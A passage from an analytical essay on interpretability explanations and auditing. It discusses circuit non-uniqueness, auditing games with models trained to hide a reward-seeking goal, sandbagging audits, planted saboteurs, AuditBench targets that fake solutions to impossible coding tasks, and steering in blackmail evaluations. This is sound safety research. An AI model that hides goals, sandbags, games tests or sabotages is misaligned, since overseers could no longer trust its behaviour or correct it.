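The decoder also produced an odd claim about arithmetic, which has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Asked what else Llama was representing, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. In 2024, Meng and colleagues found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error. This is good evidence for the second view's claim that the way to test an explanation is to act on it. It doesn't help settle whether the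 producer should be the one to act, because the experiment came before the decoder and wasn't designed to test its answers.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests two ways to help the reader. Assistants could make claims that people can test, or developers could reward assistants for how well people perform after reading their answers, perhaps using a language model in place of people. Testable claims seem safer, because an assistant trained with such a substitute might learn to write in ways that help only the substitute.

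### A survey of practitioners

Supporters of combining the roles can point to evidence that people often have trouble getting explanations used in decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, and set aside nine who had used only models simple enough to understand directly. They report that 38.2% of the remaining 34 could not integrate explanations into their workflows and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers.

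The answers people ticked were milder. Thirteen said they had "encountered challenges" integrating the methods, which doesn't mean they failed. Fifteen found it challenging "to understand or explain" the results to end users, an option that covers both the respondent's own confusion and the audience's. About three quarters said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately, although the researchers note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

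The sample is also small and unlike the teams in the chatbot example. Of the 34 people, 24 were academics and six worked in industry. Most had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share of people with integration problems could be from about 24% to 55%.

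The survey can show that these problems are common enough to take seriously, but not that joining the roles would solve them, because it didn't compare people who acted on their own explanations with people who received someone else's. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They had run the methods themselves, so this problem didn't come from receiving explanations from someone else. Under the second view, they could at least check an explanation by acting on it and seeing what happens.

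### What a second person catches

The Sonnet audit illustrates the kind of knowledge that could be lost in a handoff. According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, and Lindsey's team had to run more experiments to understand the result. If the team had passed one of those vectors to an auditor with the label "suppresses evaluation awareness", the auditor could easily have rerun the tests, found no blackmail and concluded that Sonnet was safe.

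The same search is also a reason to want an outsider. If a team keeps trying vectors until the model misbehaves, it may end up with one that causes the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely for Sonnet, but warns against selecting vectors by how much misbehaviour they produce. But the researchers who ran the search know which result would count as a discovery, so they are poor judges of whether they stopped searching at the right point.

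Pragmatic researchers do make some use of outsiders. Google DeepMind advises people to talk to someone outside the project when their two weeks are up. It also praises an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it, which would have been pointless if those researchers had already known the goal.

An invented case in Barez's agenda shows how much could depend on the doctor. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the medical system suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the system neglected jet lag, which the agenda treats as the more probable diagnosis, and the proposed remedy is to steer the system's features to correct this. But jet lag doesn't cause shortness of breath, and many doctors would worry about a blood clot in the lung, a known risk of long flights.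 If a single agent decides what the error is, makes the edit and verifies it, a mistake about the error can pass through all three steps, leaving only the doctor to notice it.

### Work whose use nobody knows yet

All three versions count against research with no application in sight. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such research from their criticism, which they direct at methods that promise to help somebody. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda's team with the story of Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful.

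*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao argues that someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models will probably be very different from current ones. Gao also denies that such work lacks feedback, since researchers can, for example, switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs the task. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behaviour had over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in new models that they train to be easier to interpret. One commenter replied that no human could hold all the detail of an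 AI system in mind, and that if Gao wants only a better partial understanding, it is unclear how that aim differs from the pragmatic one.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when research is judged by task scores, the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The Sonnet vector arguably fits this description. Google DeepMind accepts that some of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it.

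Some of this work does get used, often by people who didn't produce it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Researchers described them in 2021 and 2022, and they later influenced the design of Mamba, Gu and Dao's new type of language model. The people who found induction heads could not have worked toward that use themselves, because Mamba did not exist yet. In cases like this, the separation between producer and recipient is unavoidable, and the recipient may have only what the producer wrote down.

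## The case against relying on the producer's explanation

A recipient who has only the producer's explanation can't tell how many others would have fitted the model equally well. People who hold the third view think there are often many. If so, a producer with a stake in the outcome can pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false. Even a producer with no stake has to pick one, and may choose badly.

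### Why an explanation cannot settle a dispute

This argument comes from work on automated decisions about people. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, where producer and recipient want the same thing, with adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detector wants its doctors to understand the system. A bank that has to explain a loan refusal would prefer an explanation the applicant can't contest.

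Bordt and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after the decision. These include feature attributions and counterfactuals, which name a change that would have reversed the decision. In an invented example, a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands of euros, adds 10 for living in certain postal districts, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. It turns down someone from another district who earns 42,000. The applicant would have got the loan with 8,000 more in income, or with an address in one of the favoured districts. Both explanations are true, but the second would matter much more to a lawyer. Real models offer more counterfactuals to choose from. On a standard credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for every individual.

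One argument against relying on the producer's explanation is that nobody can pick out the correct one, for two reasons. First, the algorithm can use only the facts in the data. If a medical dataset records age but not smoking, the algorithm may attribute an illness to age but can never attribute it to smoking. Second, a complicated function has no unique measure of how much each input contributed, so every method has to assume one. For example, some methods look at small changes to an applicant's data, while others compare the applicant with a reference population.

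The producer chooses the explanation algorithm, its settings, the exact model, and often the reference data. The choice of model matters because many models can be about equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a simple example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. An examiner can reject an unreasonable choice but has no grounds for calling one reasonable choice correct and another incorrect.

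The examiner also gains little by checking the explanation. To check whether it is related to the model at all, the examiner must be able to run cases through the model and see its decisions. But an examiner who can do this can test for discrimination directly, on data of their own choosing, so Bordt and colleagues advise the examiner to ignore the explanation. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could confirm only that the producer had run a sensible algorithm correctly.

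All of this concerns methods that explain single decisions by relating a model's inputs to its outputs. A circuit diagram is a claim about what happens in between, so it can be tested against more evidence, which might be enough to single out one explanation.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A small example shows why it might not be. A network with two neurons, u and v, has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Neuron u outputs the number of switches that are on. Neuron v outputs that number minus a half, or zero if the result is negative. The network answers "yes" if 3u − 4v is above a half.

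| Switches on | u | v | 3u − 4v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | No |

Ana says that u detects "at least one switch", because it is above 0 whenever a switch is on, and that v detects "both switches", because it is above 1 only when both are on. In her account, the network answers "yes" when u fires without v. Ben says that u detects "both switches", because it is above 1 only when both are on, and that v detects "at least one switch". In his account, the network answers "yes" when v fires without u. Both accounts match every number in the table.

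In this case, switching off v settles which account is right. The network then answers "yes" whenever any switch is on, as Ana's account predicts. Ben's account predicts that it would never answer "yes" again.

Interventions were less decisive in a slightly larger network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same task, XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, in 159 places altogether. They call an explanation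 identifiable if the field's standards of validity allow only one, but here those standards allowed far more.

The count includes cases where the same algorithm sits in a different part of the network, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the algorithm is. But preferring simpler circuits still left more than one candidate. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, but the improvement levelled off at four tasks.

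### Circuits in language models

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accepted that language models might differ. Several studies in 2026 tested this.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a token that appeared earlier in the text. They ran one circuit-finding algorithm repeatedly on common and rare tokens and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, so a recipient could easily have concluded that the models handled these tokens differently. But connections found on one kind of token also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to be by-products of the search. This kind of non-uniqueness is fairly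 harmless as long as the recipient knows about it.

A less harmless kind appears when the method varies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. The test used GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale ran a circuit-finding library with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and applied a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement for the file. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. If n_c of N analyses lead to statement c, the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree is

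F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1).

This came to 73%. Because nine different statements occurred, it could hardly have exceeded 89%. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers.

The 73% overstates the problem somewhat, because the statements also described the circuit's size, which depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits do carry information. But two analysts who disagree more than a quarter of the time about where in the model something happens are not much use to a regulator. Makou's circuits were interchangeable in what they did and Mahale's were not, perhaps because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the text.

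Other results help show when a recipient should worry. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report, in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident, so it would help if producers reported how confident the model was on the cases they studied. The level of detail also matters, because circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary from one example of a task to the next, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well may still combine several distinct mechanisms.

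### Two papers that contradicted each other

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects. Researchers trained small networks to take two reorderings and output the reordering that results from doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such a network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and picks the answer that best matches the product.

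Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case. In their account, the neurons track facts about the result, such as whether a particular object ends up in a particular place, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any reordering. They judged that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs equally well, and they couldn't replicate the rest. They also intervened on 128 trained networks. For example, when they replaced the function each neuron applies to its input with the absolute value, the networks' error went down, which their account explained but the matrix account did not.

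Both papers had passed peer review. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then showed that each had correctly described individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. The matrix account never explained how the network carried out the multiplication, and the rival account left many of the weights undetermined. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network for which the account by Stander and colleagues could not be true, and the results still supported it. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have refuted it.

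Wu and colleagues then tested explanations differently, by turning each one into a program that uses it as a shortcut to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A bad explanation can make this minimum uselessly low, but it can't push it above the network's true accuracy. Across 100 networks, the explanation by Stander and colleagues never guaranteed more than 0%. The explanation by Wu and colleagues guaranteed close to 100% for roughly half the networks and nothing for the others, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks.

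Nobody had a stake in how a small network shuffles five objects, and the researchers could test the network on every possible input. Even so, the third paper came about twenty months after the first. A recipient who had read only one of the earlier papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue that outsiders can't yet tell which findings to trust. They make three proposals:

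1. A public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Much of this material now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads.
2. Guidelines for auditors, which the community would develop from what it learns on the platform and keep revising.
3. Software that traces each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, down to a single plot, and warns followers of the claim when one of them fails.

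The worked example is an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. A study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors find no problems when they check the data and reproduce the main results. They then examine the study's metric, which is how much each component raised the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the gap between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of these components have almost no effect or the opposite effect, so the study's central claim fails.

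This is a realistic mistake, and a good guideline would catch it. But the auditors could catch it only because they had the model, the code and the data. The proposals would help less when the producer doesn't share the model with the recipient, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. Guidelines might also lead auditors to agree on a wrong answer. Even agreement is hard to get this way. Mahale compared four metrics, including the score gap, and 59% of pairs still disagreed when everyone used the same metric.

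### What recipients can do, and what it costs

Some recipients don't need a unique explanation. The monitoring team, for example, can rely on the measured error rates for feature 20,417 even if many other features would have worked as well. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic answer themselves, but it doesn't help in a dispute about why a model did something.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a more ambitious reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network's internal computation is already a step-by-step account of how it reaches an answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its own steps match the activations, layer by layer, so one explanation can be better than another even if both predict the same outputs. However, they also think that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and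 on what the reader wants to do. If they are right, an explanation can be right or wrong about the network's computation, but a producer who chooses one for somebody else is partly guessing which would be best for that person.

The most obvious remedy is to give the recipient direct access to the model, which the chatbot's auditor already needs for the untested languages. But access takes staff and computing time, and a company may have good reasons not to let outsiders copy its weights. Bordt and colleagues also say more research is needed on what an examiner can establish just by running cases through a model. An auditor with access to the internals can do more, but then becomes a producer and has to choose among the same excess of explanations. Unlike the company, though, the auditor doesn't benefit from choosing a favourable one.

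Another remedy is to have several producers work independently. This multiplies the effort of making the artifact, which uses up much of the saving that justified dividing the work. The producers also need different methods, since those who share a method can share its mistakes, as may AI explainers with similar training. They should also be independent of the company, as financial auditors are supposed to be. When they disagree, the recipient learns that something is wrong but not who is right. Stander and colleagues report that they needed extensive effort to understand why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. Makou and colleagues suggest a method that takes less work: running the same search several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This removes noise, but not errors that occur in every run.

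A recipient can also demand predictions that could turn out false. The most useful are those on which rival explanations differ, such as the effect of switching off v, so somebody has to think of a rival first. It is better for the recipient to choose the prediction, because a producer with a stake will prefer one it expects to hold. The guarantees that Wu and colleagues calculate don't require a rival, but so far they have worked only on very simple networks. Theirs had 14,400 possible inputs, all of which a computer could check in about two seconds. A failed guarantee is also hard to interpret, because the calculation may just have been too cautious.

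Using explanations only to suggest tests requires the least trust. The auditor reads the label "medical emergency", notices that the feature responds weakly to Tagalog, sends the chatbot several hundred emergency messages in Tagalog, and bases its finding entirely on the replies. The producer's only remaining influence is over where the auditor looks, and to limit it the auditor has to choose some of the tests without the producer's help. This option also gives up what made white-box evidence attractive, since tests of behaviour alone had found nothing wrong with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

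## Can the recipient turn a tool's findings into a correct conclusion?

An auditor who uses explanations only to decide where to look must still work out the right answer from those leads. The three views first make different predictions about this step. If a well-specified handoff is enough, an auditor with informative tools should usually reach the right conclusion. If using an explanation takes knowledge that comes from making it, the auditor will often have the evidence but not understand it. If recipients should rely only on what they can check, success should depend less on the tool than on whether the auditor can test a lead against something else, such as the training data or the model's replies.

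Researchers study this with auditing games. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. The first group can then check the second group's conclusions, which isn't possible with an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answer. The trained model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

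### Four teams and one hidden goal

Most later games build on the one that Marks and colleagues describe in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI that scores replies by imitating human judges. The researchers made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited others it had only read about. The behaviours that exploit the 52 mistakes have nothing in common except the high scores they supposedly earn, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it not to admit this.

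Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and their access to the model and its training data varied. After an open-ended period, each team learned of one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The teams easily found odd behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to a sushi recipe and rating itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Explaining the cause was harder, but three teams got it right. They had found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes, so they could read the full list there or ask the model to recite what it knew. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not find the cause.

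The best team gave the model sentences like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that activated. One feature was most active on training documents about reward models' mistakes. One researcher on the team found these documents in 90 minutes.

This astonished Anthropic's researchers, because they seemed to have extracted information that the model had learned but would not output. They then used the same sentence as a query in semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are to the query in meaning, and it found the documents just as well. The feature may have become active simply because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving.

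SAEs did better on the harder question of why the model would put chocolate in an omelette. A search with the recipe as the query finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and in real cases a few documents may not explain all of a model's misbehaviour. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the missing data may not be the only reason the fourth team failed. Still, the way the others succeeded fits the third view best. The best team got a lead from the feature and could check it against the documents. An outside auditor who received the same feature without the training data would have had much less evidence to work with.

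### Agents in place of human auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for proper statistics. Researchers can restart an AI agent with no memory of the game as often as they like.

In July 2025, Anthropic presented an investigator agent that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%.

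This is a smaller improvement than it sounds. If runs failed independently, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of four succeeded, and a 75% chance that at least one of ten did. So if "many" means ten or more, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the outer loop often failed to recognise the run that was right. The figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing it. And the agent sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so its failures are an imperfect guide to how human auditors would fail.

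*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging (hiding their abilities on tests). The auditors classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could also train the models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms on other models with harmless quirks, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust.

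A person and an agent did much better together in a game with easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The agent tested the models' behaviour, not their internals. A human auditor who read its reports and transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall results exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the other two saboteurs' incriminating transcripts when it assessed them individually, but those findings were lost when it condensed about 2,100 transcripts into a summary.

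### AuditBench

Tests on a handful of targets can't show which tools help auditors in general. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others depend on the situation. One target gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just outputs the answers the tests expect and presents it as a solution.

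The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving this way. They also trained every target not to confess, some more thoroughly than others, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target, and it keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. The researchers tested it in 13 configurations, with chat alone or with one extra tool:

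| Kind of tool | Configurations | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | The target's replies |
| Black-box | 4 | Replies whose opening words the investigator has chosen; messages the target writes in the user's place; continuations of plain text; results from Petri, an automated tester |
| Scaffolded black-box | 3 | The first three of these in batches of 20 or 100, with varied inputs written by a helper model |
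| White-box | 5 | Replies under either of two steering vectors; labels of active SAE features; an activation oracle's answers; the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into the words they most favour |

With 16 runs for each target and configuration, this comes to 11,648 investigations.

At the end of each run, the agent submits up to ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because an agent that is right once and wrong nine times gets full marks, while a real auditor would have to say which of the ten guesses it believed. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the scoring never penalises an agent for suspecting an innocent model. The sandbagging game included three innocent models, and the auditors initially accused all of them.

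The SAE tool closely resembles the handoff in the chatbot example. The company Goodfire trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama model and published it with labels. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on each target's activations for 50 fixed prompts, which the agent couldn't choose. They filtered out features for things like syntax and passed the remaining labels to the agent. Since Goodfire had trained the SAE before the targets existed, it may have had no feature for something a target learned later.

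The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best scaffolded black-box tool. Honesty steering, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, 13 points below chat alone. Each figure is an average over 896 runs, so luck in individual runs can't explain the drop. A different list of 14 behaviours might change the ranking of the tools.

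### How the target's training changes the result

Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The average was 22.2% on targets that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. White-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

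A producer who had tested a white-box tool only on the easiest group of models could have reported a real benefit that disappeared on the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on all the groups because they don't know which one future models will resemble. Scaffolded black-box tools did better than white-box tools even under the training that suited white-box tools best.

SAEs had their clearest success with a target, from the easiest group, that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government prompted it to question the target about AI policy until the bias showed. The labels only had to raise a subject the agent would otherwise have missed, not describe the target's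 motives accurately, since the target's replies then supplied the proof. Other tools worked better on this target. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

On the target that favours Anthropic's researchers, the agent succeeded by having the target write messages in the user's place, while no white-box tool helped. The target wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies. With the scaffolded version of this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the target trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

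### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Because a tool can produce relevant evidence that isn't enough to identify the behaviour, they added a second test, in which a model that knew the answer judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor in the right direction. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the investigator's results, and the researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. A judge that knows the answer will notice clues more easily than an investigator that doesn't, so hindsight could explain some of the gap where it is measured with the second test. The researchers attribute the gap to three causes.

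Agents often left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The scaffolded version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours in targets trained on documents, but agents with the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used tools badly. When they could choose the opening words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

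Noisy tools distracted the agents from better ideas. Petri summarises test conversations, most of them about opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with the 14 planted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri hardly ever raised. Honesty steering had a similar effect. Steered targets often falsely confessed to misalignment, which the agents then investigated. On the easiest group of targets, agents with Petri scored 5 percentage points lower than agents with chat alone, and agents with honesty steering scored 11 points lower.

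Sometimes the agents read the relevant evidence but still didn't form the right hypothesis. For the target that cheats on programming tests, the SAE tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the target an impossible problem and observing what it did. Agents could also misread black-box evidence. For a target that grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents took it for sycophancy.

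A better handoff can help with the unused tools. The scaffolded versions work well because the helper model writes varied inputs that the agent wouldn't have thought of. The raw output of the SAE and the activation oracle was too long and noisy for an agent, so the researchers filtered it in several stages and tuned the settings on targets whose behaviour they knew. On the second view, this kind of knowledge belongs to the toolmaker and is hard to pass on. The researchers passed some of it on by building it into software, but the white-box tools still did worse than the scaffolded ones.

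A specification could also reduce the distraction. If the entry on error rates had included how often honesty steering makes a target confess to something false, the agent might have ignored more of the confessions. The activation oracle needs the same kind of warning, since it can sound confident when it is wrong.

But a specification would have done little to help the agent with the programming feature. The sheet for "medical emergency" starts with a precise question about one feature, and every other entry depends on it. In an open-ended audit, nobody has such a question yet. A producer who knew that the programming feature mattered because the target cheats on impossible problems would already have finished the audit. This is a weakness in the first view, and it affects auditors far more than monitors, who know what they are looking for.

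AuditBench doesn't establish the second view, though. None of its configurations has an investigator who trained the SAE and studied its features, so it can't show that such a person would have made the connection. The agents' mistakes with Petri's summaries also suggest that much of the difficulty is in forming hypotheses, whatever form the evidence takes.

### A tool that names the behaviour

The gap can remain even when a tool comes close to stating the hidden behaviour in a sentence. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model describe its own habits. They trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours and then attached it to the AuditBench targets, which it had never seen. It correctly described the hidden behaviour at least some of the time on 50 of the 56 targets,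 but the AuditBench investigator agent succeeded in only 59% of runs when given the adapter.

This is partly because "at least some of the time" is a low bar. The adapter also has a high false positive rate and tends to report behaviours from its training that the model it is examining doesn't have. In such a list, the true statement looks much like the others, so the agent has to test them to find out which one is true.

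Shenoy and colleagues report that the next-best tool reached 53%, but they appear to have used figures from before Sheshadri and colleagues fixed an error in some of the targets. The current figure for the best scaffolded tool is 58.0%, almost the same as the adapter's score. The two scores may not be strictly comparable if the adapter was tested on the older targets.

The adapter's results also show that a list of behaviours may not explain their cause. Other researchers had used Llama to rebuild the model with the hidden goal of high scores. Across 100 questions, this model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 odd behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. None of the answers included the goal of pleasing reward models. An auditor would have had a much longer list of symptoms but would still have had to work out the cause, as the human teams did with the training data.

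### Planted faults and natural ones

All these results come from models in which researchers deliberately planted faults. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly legible part of what it represents. A real fault that developed gradually over long training might be spread more thinly and be harder to find with white-box tools. These tools could therefore perform worse on real faults than they did on AuditBench.

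Planting a fault can also damage the model in unintended ways. The data error that Sheshadri and colleagues fixed had led many of the targets with the stronger training to finish a reply and then write the user's next message. These invented messages appeared in about 20% of the investigation transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and reran the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that noticed the invented messages would have found a genuine fault, but the scoring would have counted that finding as wrong.

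This kind of damage may also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace trained replacements for 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when they answer yes-or-no questions. The replacements follow the same rules, but the training method preserves more of the original model's abilities. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule where the replacement's general knowledge and conversation had improved most.

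They then made 163 small models of their own, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor could question each model and use honesty steering, SAE features or a method related to the logit lens. All three tools helped it identify the racial bias. Honesty steering slightly lowered the auditor's average score on the age bias, by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though it had helped with the racial bias in the same base model.

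This is hard to correct for because the effect of a target's quality doesn't always go in the same direction. Among the models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy also gave internal readings with more words relevant to the bias, but among the models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability gave readings with fewer relevant words. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the quality of the target causes the difference. Still, a producer who reports that a tool "helps auditors" based on one set of targets leaves out much of what the recipient needs to know. The entry on coverage should describe the hidden behaviour and how researchers trained it into the model.

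### Whether a stronger investigator would help

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator would probably avoid some of its mistakes. A stronger agent might well try every tool at least once, or see that growing cheerfulness isn't the same as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. The human auditor of the saboteurs succeeded where the automated summary failed, just by going through the most suspicious transcripts.

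However, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, with three interpretability tools and found that it predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better with them than from the transcript alone. The model had to judge a proposed cause rather than search for an unknown fault, so the result doesn't settle how a strong agent would do on AuditBench. It does suggest that some of the difficulty comes from what the tools report, and that a more capable recipient wouldn't remove it.

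A more direct test would be to rerun all 13 configurations with a stronger investigator and measure the difference between its scores with a tool and with chat alone. The difference matters because a stronger investigator would probably also do better with chat alone. If both scores rose by the same amount, auditing would have improved, but the recipient would be getting no more out of the producer's work than before.

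## Does the explanation add to what the recipient could learn without it?

An artifact's uplift is how much better the recipient does with it than without it. Uplift can be zero even when the explanation is accurate and the recipient reaches the right conclusion, because the recipient may have been able to reach it without the explanation. On the sheet for feature 20,417, the catch rate is 27 percentage points above the keyword list's but 2 points below the small language model's. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the producer also gives the baseline, which is whatever the recipient would have used instead of the feature.

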